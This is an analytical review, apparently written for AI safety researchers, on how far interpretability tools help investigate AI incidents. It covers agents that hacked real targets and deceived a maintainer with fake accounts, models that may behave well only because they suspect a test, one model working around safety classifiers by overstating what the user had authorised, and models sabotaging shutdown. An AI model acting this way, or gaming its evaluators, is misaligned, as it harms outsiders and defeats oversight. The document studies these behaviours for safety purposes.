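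By contrast, AISI's 16 clarifications changed nothing, most likely because its continuations began after Mythos 5 had already set up an account and posted to the project. Anthropic also replayed the transcript from the middle and late stages of the attack. The model stopped on its own in only 2% of those replays, and in 5% when it had evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Both teams therefore found that information about the victims made little difference once the attack was under way.

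The kind of edit may also matter. Anthropic put the thought about harm into the model's own reasoning, while AISI put facts into a summary. Inserting the same sentence into both the reasoning and the summary, early and late, would separate the two effects.

Anthropic suggests a kind of momentum, which it had also seen in its own incidents. It considered the overreach somewhat less severe than in the Python case, because Mythos 5 had tried permitted methods first and the faulty instructions made it very difficult for those methods to succeed. It judged the model more harshly on dishonesty, because it had never before seen a model manipulate real people in this way.

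Reading the model's internals might have mattered for that second judgement. If Mythos 5 recognised the maintainer as a real person, the fake accounts were an attempt to deceive him. If it sincerely believed he was part of an exercise, it was reckless and badly mistaken, which is a different fault. In September, Anthropic had used natural language autoencoders and the template lens to look for that kind of mismatch in the same model, and found only weak signs.

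Bot Mutiny describes the October assessment's replays, edits and use of other language models as graders, along with the limits of each, but doesn't mention activations. A summary can leave things out, but this one would probably have included any reading of the model's internals that changed the diagnosis. On the four-grade scale, the contribution from model internals is *absent* in AISI's investigation and very unlikely to be higher than *supporting* in Anthropic's.

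The two teams differed mainly over newer models, and internal evidence did not cause that difference either. When Anthropic replayed the transcript with these models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, each began the attack in at most 13% of replays. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the low rates. AISI could not rule out that the newer models held back because they recognized a test.

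### Better training, or a recognized test?

The disagreement is based largely on AISI's broader evaluation, in which models attempted hacking challenges in 100 simulated scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. For the cases where it didn't, they identified the usual reason in its chain of thought.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
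|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Attack rates alone give investigators little information. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had a rate of 0%, but Opus 5.5 usually wrote that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 usually wrote that it wouldn't work. A more capable GPT-5.5 might therefore attack. The 8% rate for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of 200 runs.

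Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often. This may be because Anthropic trained the newer models to respect limits, or because they became better at noticing when someone is testing them.

To see why behaviour struggles to separate these, let s be the share of test runs in which a model suspects an alignment test. The attack rate that the tester observes is

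observed rate = s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when not suspicious).

The tester wants to know how often the model attacks when it isn't suspicious, since that is closest to how it would act in real use. Suppose a model attacks in 1% of all runs and never attacks when suspicious. It then attacks in 2% of the remaining runs if it is suspicious half the time, but in 50% of them if it is suspicious 98% of the time.

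A model may suspect a test without saying so, so the tester can't rule out suspicion by looking only at runs where the model never mentions one. Asking the model directly is no more reliable, because the question suggests an answer. When asked, Mythos 5 identified the exercise as at least partly an alignment test in 45% of its answers, but it had raised this unprompted in 2% of runs.

The formula makes the most pessimistic explanation somewhat less plausible, namely that Opus 5.5 was just as aggressive as Mythos 5 whenever it thought it was unobserved. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. For the pessimistic explanation to hold, it would have had to be suspicious in more than 98% of runs. That seems high but not impossible for a model that often mentions the possibility of a test. A mixture of some real improvement and some caution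 under observation is easier to believe.

Anthropic's training comparison doesn't resolve this. Using more alignment environments reduced biased reasoning, which supports the training explanation, but those environments resemble alignment tests. A model trained on them might learn to respect limits, to recognise such tests, or both.

A model that suspects an alignment test has a reason to behave well, but one that suspects a simulation has an excuse to attack, since nobody would get hurt. In Anthropic's rebuilt exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly a third of runs, always after calling their surroundings simulated. In AISI's evaluation, the same two models attempted delivery in 1% of runs or fewer. The tasks and scoring differed, so awareness may not explain the gap, but either figure alone would be a misleading guide to how these models behave.

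AISI had the most trouble with GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it left that model out of its main analysis of the incident. Such statements aren't reliable evidence that a model is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a model expressed the same suspicion in 0.76% of internal traffic, where the work was real.

### Turning down the suspicion

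Steering offers a way to change s without changing the test. Researchers find a direction v that separates situations the model treats as tests from comparable ones it treats as real, then subtract some or all of it from each activation h:

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

Here v has length 1, and α sets how much of the activation's component along v to remove. Setting α to 1 removes all of it. For example, if an activation had only two numbers, (3, 4), and v were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4). The researchers then repeat the evaluation and count the attacks again.

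If the suppression worked perfectly, s would be zero and the observed rate would be the one the tester wants to measure. A jump from 1% to 40% in a newer Claude model would mean that the model had behaved well mostly because it thought it was being tested. A rate that stayed near 1% would support Anthropic's explanation.

Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind for the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When it suppressed internal representations linked to recognizing a test, the model misbehaved more often in some evaluations. Anthropic concluded that suspicion of being tested probably explained some, but not all, of the model's good behaviour. Behavioural testing alone could not have supported that conclusion, because the model's surroundings were the same with and without the suppression.

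Alignment tests tend to involve danger and temptation, so a direction that separates them from ordinary work may also represent harm. Removing it could make the model reckless for a reason unrelated to being watched. AISI's paired questions would help distinguish these effects. If the model still answered that an attack would hurt a real person but attacked more often, the researchers could be more confident that they had removed the representation of being tested and left the representation of harm. They should also try removing random directions of similar size, because any disturbance to the activations can change what a model does.

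Anthropic has more recently published how often internal readings show test awareness shaping what its models do. According to cheema, the readings showed this in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. If the figure for Opus 5.5 carried over to AISI's scenarios, and the model otherwise attacked as often as Mythos 5, it would have attempted delivery in about 38% of runs (0.64 × 60%), but AISI saw no attempts. On those assumptions, test awareness explains well under half of the improvement.

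But the figure may not carry over, because a hacking exercise with a tempting forbidden route could be much easier to recognize as a test than an average audit, and the readings may miss some awareness. Suppressing test awareness would provide the estimate of its effect that cheema found missing from the Mythos 5.2 system card. Running AISI's 100 scenarios on Opus 5.5 with its test awareness suppressed would answer the open question more directly than another round of replays.

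Outside of tests, Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use of Mythos 5.1 found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. So newer models still sometimes exceed their permissions. However, ordinary work seldom presents a model with an impossible hacking task, so a low rate there is weak evidence of how it would handle one.

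### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI had disclosed its own intrusion involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The Record includes that announcement, along with Anthropic's and AISI's, in a growing list of cases where frontier systems acted against real targets during testing. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, all of which investigators can study in transcripts. Järviniemi and colleagues cite the case as evidence that the problem extends beyond one developer, but they mention no finding about it from model activations.

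Anthropic based one of its own evaluations on parts of the attack. Across the evaluations it built from this and other incidents, Mythos 5 was again the model most prone to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders. This makes it less likely that such behaviour requires something peculiar to OpenAI's systems, but it can't show what caused OpenAI's agents to attack.

When several agents are involved, an investigator may also have to examine more than one run. In AISI's incident, some agents acted on instructions that an earlier agent had left in public. Rerunning a later agent without those instructions would show whether they affected it, and its activations could at most show how it interpreted them. An investigator looking for the root cause would have to examine the earlier agent's run to find out why it wrote them.

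## Do internal methods find more when the true cause is known?

Internal methods have found planted faults that other methods missed, but in most direct comparisons careful questioning did as well or better. Researchers can make these comparisons because they know the right answer in advance. In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a model, and another team, which doesn't know what the fault is, tries to find it. The first team can then check the second team's answer. After a real incident, nobody has a known answer to check against, so a plausible but wrong diagnosis may never be discovered.

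### A model that played to its graders

Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). Its researchers gave a model a secret aim: to do whatever reward models (the models that score answers during training) would rate highly, even where the rating was a mistake. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the researchers first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as including chocolate in recipes, but others were not, such as avoiding sending people to a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

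*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden aim. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were one of several techniques in the game, and that teams succeeded by inspecting active features. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, since three wins out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same people can't play again because they now know the answer.

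AI agents can play auditing games as often as researchers like. Anthropic built such agents for *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, and they helped separate the value of the SAE from the value of its training data. The agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the faulty model, but they failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The SAE may have served mainly as a complicated way to search for the incriminating documents, or it may never have learned a feature for an idea that was rare in its own training data. Either way, a developer who has the documents can more easily search them directly. When agents could search only the pretraining text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

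### Finding the motive without the data

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) did better when the training data was unavailable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE only on generic text and gave them to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the 2025 game. The agent won if its report established that the model was knowingly exploiting documented biases in reward models. Anthropic reports that the agent won 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. The SAE's features revealed individual habits, such as including chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

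A success rate of 13% is more useful than it sounds if the investigator can afford many attempts. If runs were independent, ten of them would include at least one correct report with probability

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75,

compared with about 0.26 at a rate of 3%. But the investigator would then have ten reports, most of them wrong, and would need some other way to recognize the right one.

The researchers also had help that an investigator of a real fault would lack. They placed the NLA just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at the usual, later position often named particular biases but did not mention reward models. The researchers had also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. This was reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, and they checked the new rules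 against 22 hand-graded reports. But the change probably helped NLAs more than it helped data searches.

NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. Those agents did worse than agents with only the pretraining text. They tended to assume that the fault came from later stages of training and searched there, but the explanation was in the pretraining text. For agents with only that text, NLAs were almost a distraction.

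### Fifty-six models with fourteen faults

In a much broader test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

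The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. The table shows some of the overall results.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
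| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated tester, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work on the model's text. Most of their advantage came from a second model that wrote varied prompts, because without it the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

Internal tools helped most clearly on the easiest group, models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The five internal tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. In one case, the agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs using chat alone, eight using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and 14 using activation oracles, which answer questions about activations. It found the bias in 15 runs by choosing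 the start of the model's reply with generated prompts. On models with the stronger training against confessing, internal tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

A tool can produce useful evidence without helping the investigator, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Some agents barely used their tools, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion without generated prompts, the agent never tried it. Other tools produced false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents spent time investigating those. An agent could also miss the meaning of good evidence. In a model that cheated by hardcoding test answers, an SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking the model general questions about puzzles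 and code.

A better investigator might narrow this gap, since the researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even at the time. The gap would also matter after a real incident, because someone has to decide which of thousands of descriptions or features to test in follow-up experiments.

AuditBench also differs from a postmortem because its agents have to discover *what* is wrong with a model, whereas xAI and OpenAI already knew that their chatbots were praising Hitler or flattering users and needed to know why. The results are therefore better evidence about testing before release. In that kind of testing, conversation alone can reveal many problems. Anthropic's red-teaming agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a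 person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones, though the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage.

Concealment is harder to deal with. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game in which testers who could see only models' outputs couldn't identify which models were deliberately underperforming. SAEs and probes later looked promising on those models, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that by then the researchers knew which ones were underperforming. The same caution applies to any incident where investigators examine a model's internals after they have settled on a cause.

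### Models that give a false reason

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested internal tools when a model's account of itself was in doubt, as it was after the Claude intrusions. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it, by following a hidden rule. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a different rule. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the others.

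When the models' answers were truthful, questioning the models worked at least as well as any internal method. When the answers were untruthful, methods based on gradients, which measure how sensitive a decision is to each part of the input, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which shows the words an activation would produce if the model stopped at that layer, gave no reliable benefit.

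The useful methods showed which facts decided the answer. The others mostly showed which facts were in the input, which the agent could already read. But the agent couldn't choose its ten examples. An investigator who could change one fact at a time and see how the decision changed would get much the same information as from the gradients, without needing access to the model's internals.

### Some planted faults are easier to find than others

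The way researchers plant a fault strongly affects whether internal tools can find it. Szablewski and colleagues gave small models three harmless quirks, including a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts, using seven training methods that produced each quirk about equally often. Activation oracles helped identify the quirk about 41% of the time on average, but only about 11% when the researchers had worked it into the model's normal preference training, the method closest to how a real fault would arise. When a fresh model learned a quirk by imitating one of these models, the average was 16%.

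One likely reason is that brief training on unusual text leaves obvious traces. If an SAE or an oracle detects submarines in a conversation about something else, the investigator can infer that the model was trained on text about submarines. GPT-4o's flattery came from a large update that combined several changes, so its traces were probably more spread out.

Planting a fault can also make a model harder to read, because careless training damages it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models more gently. The logit lens improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability, so Zhong and colleagues' poor result for that tool may be partly due to damaged models. Because the two effects bias results in opposite directions, an average over planted faults could overestimate or underestimate how well the tools would do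 on real ones.

### Faults that nobody planted

The most relevant comparison for postmortems is *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), in which Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran open models on real user conversations, looked for unexpected behaviour and investigated it by editing the prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was given a short program and got the range of a function's return values wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, answering 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The names of the function's inputs caused the mistake. When the investigating agent changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30 attempts.

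The researchers then hid these results and asked other agents to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour. Some agents had only the transcript, and others could also use activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs. None of the tools improved the predictions. For Gemma, their effect on the score ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 across settings, which is indistinguishable from zero on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Replacing the investigating model with one from OpenAI or Google made no difference.

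The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour but not the link between them. NLA output included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. This explains much of the contrast with auditing games. A planted fault shows up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, while the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually something in the prompt, where many other things are active too. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, also reports that activation oracles brought no clear gains for investigating agents, but it cites Karvonen's work, so it adds little independent support.

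The test disadvantaged interpretability in two ways. The researchers barred steering, because changing a model's activations comes close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. They also kept only behaviours that a clean edit to the prompt could explain, and for those, prompt editing already gives the answer for $1 to $2 per investigation. The result is weaker evidence about questions that no prompt edit can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed what a model did.

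Karvonen and colleagues also questioned whether internal tools are needed to think of the right explanation. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. For every behaviour, the cause the NLA had suggested was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. When the behaviour was Claude ignoring a rigged calculator, that cause was the first guess in all 20 attempts. This weakens the best example of a diagnosis settled by internal evidence, since Anthropic could have got the correct hypothesis by asking a model. Anthropic would still have needed evidence to choose that hypothesis over deliberate deception. The descriptions may also have contained hints, because their writers knew the answers.

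### Models that resisted shutdown

Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained a more alarming behaviour in July 2025 without using interpretability tools. Palisade Research had reported that some models, when told that their machine was about to shut down, sabotaged the shutdown to finish a set of maths problems. This looked like a drive for self-preservation.

*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* describes how the team rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model requested problems one at a time and learned when it received the third that its next request would trigger the shutdown. The team counted it as complying only if it made that request immediately, so looking around first was a failure even if the model sabotaged nothing. The team ran each version 1,000 times.

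| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the maths is finished | 100% |

The team found the explanation by reading Gemini's reasoning. Whenever the model failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish the maths or save its progress. It also often raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. With the clearer instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never resisted in 500 runs each.

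The last row of the table is the most convincing because it removes the conflict between the two tasks without adding an order to obey. An order can hide the cause of a behavior, as xAI's order did with Grok 4's habit of consulting Musk. The step from 84% to 100% is a little less clear because the new wording also included an instruction to keep requesting problems. That instruction was added after some runs in which the model had interpreted accepting shutdown as doing nothing.

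The team argued that conflicting instructions were enough to explain everything it saw, so the test gave little evidence of a survival drive. The team didn't claim to have ruled one out. In the comments below the post, one critic replied that the model had still reasoned that staying on would help it finish its task, and that such reasoning is what makes shutdown resistance worrying. In the critic's view, the clearer prompt only outweighed this reasoning. The team answered that a model pursuing its assigned task is much easier to control than one with a drive to survive regardless of its task, and that nothing in the results pointed to such a drive.

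In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance in other models but didn't end it, and Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Wording explains some of the difference from DeepMind's results, because Palisade's instructions also worked less well than DeepMind's in DeepMind's own test. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, found that moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt made models less likely to obey it.

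Later evidence is mixed. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes another DeepMind study in which scheming almost disappeared when the prompts stopped emphasizing the model's goal. It also describes a Berkeley–Santa Cruz study in which models protected other models from shutdown without any such prompting.

The DeepMind post's results support trying simple methods first, though the post doesn't state this as a general rule. Reading the model's reasoning and rewording a prompt take little time, and changing the prompt tests a cause directly. If removing the conflict stops the behaviour, there is much less left for a survival feature to explain. If the behaviour persists, as it did in Grok 4, the investigator has a good reason to examine the model's internals and a more specific thing to look for.

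### With the records and without them

Going by these results, a developer with full records will usually make more progress by searching training data and comparing versions of the model than by interpreting activations. Internal tools should still help sometimes, mainly by suggesting where to search. The agents that looked for a hidden motive in the wrong stage of training needed such a suggestion. A developer can also compare a faulty model's activations with those of an earlier checkpoint, and Szablewski and colleagues' strongest results generally depended on having such a reference.

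Interpretability should help more, but succeed less often, when an investigator has only the model. Without training data, NLAs made the agent at least four times as likely to find the hidden motive, but it still failed in about six runs out of seven. Researchers had planted the fault and used the tool at a layer they already knew to be promising, so the failure rate would probably be higher with an unfamiliar model and a fault from ordinary training.

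## Can outsiders use interpretability after an incident?

Outsiders have used interpretability to explain several public chatbot failures, but they usually had to examine a different model from the one that failed. Only someone who has a model's weights can compute its activations, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models secret. Outside researchers therefore look for an open model with a similar fault and hope the cause is the same.

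### Usernames in the vocabulary

In early 2023, ChatGPT couldn't repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" and usually replied with "distribute" instead. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) described a set of these "glitch tokens", which made OpenAI's models evade the request, insult the user or give varying answers at a setting that should always produce the same one.

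They found the strings by looking inside two open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Rumbelow and Watkins were studying how these embeddings cluster, and noticed strange strings among the tokens closest to the average of the whole vocabulary. If e is a token's embedding and c is the average of all 50,257, the distance is

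d = ‖e − c‖.

They then asked OpenAI's closed models to repeat the strings, and the models often failed.

The probable cause is that OpenAI built the vocabulary from text in which these strings were common, then trained the models on text in which they were rare. Training barely adjusts the embedding of a token that rarely appears, so the model learns almost nothing about how to handle it. SolidGoldMagikarp was the username of a Reddit user who posted constantly in a forum devoted to counting. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traced other glitch tokens, such as "quickShip" and "isSpecialOrderable", to the code behind shopping websites.

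GPT-2 and GPT-J were good stand-ins because they share a vocabulary with GPT-3. Strings picked out using the open models made the closed models fail too, which is fairly strong evidence for the explanation, although GPT-3 also had trouble repeating ordinary word fragments such as "ertain". A more direct test would replace a glitch token's embedding with that of a common word and see whether the odd behaviour stopped, but only OpenAI could have run that test on ChatGPT.

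Outsiders could use open models to predict which strings would cause trouble in a closed model, but not what the closed model would write. One user in the thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) reported that ChatGPT reliably answered "distribute" while a closely related OpenAI model reliably answered "disperse", which let the user tell the models apart.

OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT by February 14, though one of its older models still behaved strangely. The company doesn't seem to have explained the change, so we can't tell whether it accepted the diagnosis or just blocked the symptom. Either way, looking inside a model had exposed a fault that few people would have found by chatting.

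### Bible verses and decimals

In 2024, users noticed that several leading chatbots said 9.11 was larger than 9.8. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, investigated the mistake in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

Transluce worked with neurons, the individual units inside a model's layers. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, had trained another model to describe each of Llama's roughly 459,000 neurons. Transluce's tool uses these descriptions to group the neurons that matter for an answer. For the decimal question, it showed groups associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. When Transluce suppressed such neurons, Llama gave the right answer.

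This intervention is better evidence than a description alone, but the question has only two possible answers, so almost any disturbance could turn a wrong answer into a right one. To check for this, researchers could suppress random neurons for comparison and test many pairs of decimals, including some the model already compares correctly.

The same caution applies to a user's experiment in the comments on *Introducing Transluce*. Llama had answered that there were no r's in "berry". The user found active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees, and suppressed them. Llama then gave the correct answer, two. The explanation is appealing, but one corrected answer can't rule out luck.

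Another commenter asked how the tool would work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. It can't read their neurons, because their weights aren't public. An outsider could still ask those models which *price* is higher, $9.11 or $9.80, to see whether a clearer context removes the mistake. But even if it did, the mistake could have come from associations with either Bible verses or software versions, where 9.11 is also later than 9.8. No developer of a closed chatbot seems to have publicly adopted Transluce's explanation.

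### The seahorse emoji

There is no seahorse emoji, but in 2025 many chatbots told users that there was. When asked for it, ChatGPT often wrote the wrong emoji, corrected itself and tried again, which Futurism described as stammering.

The researcher Theia Vogel examined this failure in Llama 3.3 70B, another open model, using the logit lens to see which words each layer pointed to. In the later layers, Vogel saw the model combining the ideas of a seahorse and an emoji. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes a similar explanation from Brian Huang, that the model builds an activation for "seahorse + emoji" but nothing in its vocabulary matches it.

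A toy example shows what happens next. Suppose an activation has three numbers, for sea life, horses and emoji, and the model has built (1.0, 0.8, 1.2). The final step multiplies these by the numbers for each possible output and adds up the results:

| Possible output | Its numbers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji (doesn't exist) | (1, 1, 1) | 3.0 |
| Tropical fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2.2 |
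| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 2.0 |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 1.8 |

With the first row missing, the model outputs the fish emoji. It can't predict this because it has no information about which emoji it wrote until that emoji comes back as input. It may then detect the error and start again.

Vogel compared this with a request for a fish emoji, which does exist, and there the last step worked. The comparison is useful, but it isn't an intervention on the model. Researchers could intervene by adding an output for a seahorse emoji to Llama, with weights based on how the model represents other animals and their emoji. If Llama chose the new output and stopped correcting itself, the explanation would have much stronger support.

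The logit lens also doesn't explain why models think the emoji exists. *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes two of Vogel's guesses, that many people in the training data also think it exists, or that the models generalize from other sea creatures that have emoji. To choose between them, a researcher would need the training data, which Meta hasn't released even though Llama's weights are public. Again, no chatbot developer appears to have endorsed the explanation.

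### When is a stand-in good enough?

A stand-in model is most useful when it shares the part that causes the fault. The glitch-token case met this condition because the models shared a vocabulary. The seahorse explanation probably carries over to ChatGPT and Claude, since they also choose from a fixed set of tokens. The Bible-verse explanation is the least certain of the three because it depends on associations that one small model happened to learn.

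Two models can make the same mistake for different reasons, so an explanation from an open model is only a hypothesis about a closed one. The best an outsider can do is use it to make a prediction they can test through a chat window, preferably one that doesn't also follow from rival explanations.

This approach works less well for agent incidents. Mythos 5's recklessness presumably depended on Anthropic's training environments, which no open model has been through. Researchers could put an open model in the same situation and read its activations when it attacked, but they would learn about that model's reasons rather than Mythos 5's. The main alternative is for researchers to work inside the company.

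### What METR could examine

Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate the Claude intrusions with wide access to transcripts and staff. In its description of the agreement, Anthropic didn't promise access to weights or activations. As of November 23, 2026, METR's list of publications included two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report but no report on the incidents.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, and describes the investigators' access in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

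The independent investigators couldn't run the model responsible for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Without the model, the investigators couldn't use interpretability, ask the model follow-up questions, or rerun it from an edited transcript. They therefore couldn't run experiments like the ones that had overturned Anthropic's first account of Claude's behaviour. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* complained about this.

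The scope was narrow too. OpenAI asked the team to look only at events from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR gives a formal start date of June 26, but nearly all its transcripts came from the shorter period. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, where a root cause would most likely be.

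OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR's private report had over 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. METR acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its judgement calls when drafting the report, but it stands by its conclusions.

There was so much text that the team had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

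Activations might have helped with this problem. A probe trained to detect deception could have scored every token, and the humans could have used those scores to choose which passages to read, without relying on Sol's opinion. The probe would have produced false alarms, especially in a hacking exercise. Natural language autoencoders would have been far too slow to use everywhere. If each transcript were a million tokens long, describing every token would have produced about 650 billion tokens of text, and many transcripts were longer than that.

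About a month earlier, METR had set out what a fuller investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour, complete transcripts or environments, and interviews with staff. METR also wanted to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs had strengthened the behaviour, which requires access to training data. It expected this to take weeks or months. The Hugging Face team got most of the transcripts and some of the interviews.

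### Moving in with the developers

Both companies have since let evaluators work inside their offices for longer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. It isn't clear whether this access includes the tools that Anthropic's researchers use to read activations.

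OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce published the clearest terms. From early December, its staff have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw chains of thought, selected alignment evaluations, safety documents and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* does not list access to weights or activations, and it says the access is not comparable to an employee's.

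Transluce built the tool that reads Llama's neurons, but it doesn't have access to activations from OpenAI's models. It may use some of its own tools on those models, though these would have to work on text. Transluce can ask for more access, and will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. It can't publish results about internal-only models, which would be a serious restriction after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where most of the agents ran on an internal-only model.

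Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people work at OpenAI to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. They will look at training, evaluations and internal use under "scoped rules of access", and may explain publicly how those rules limited them.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders get | Weights or activations? |
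|---|---|---|
| METR on the Claude intrusions | Transcripts and staff | Not promised |
| METR at Anthropic | Equipment, workspace and internal tools | Unclear |
| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack | Transcripts, agents' messages and staff | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Some models, raw reasoning, evaluations, transcripts | Not among the listed terms |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Scoped access to training, evaluations and internal use | Unclear |
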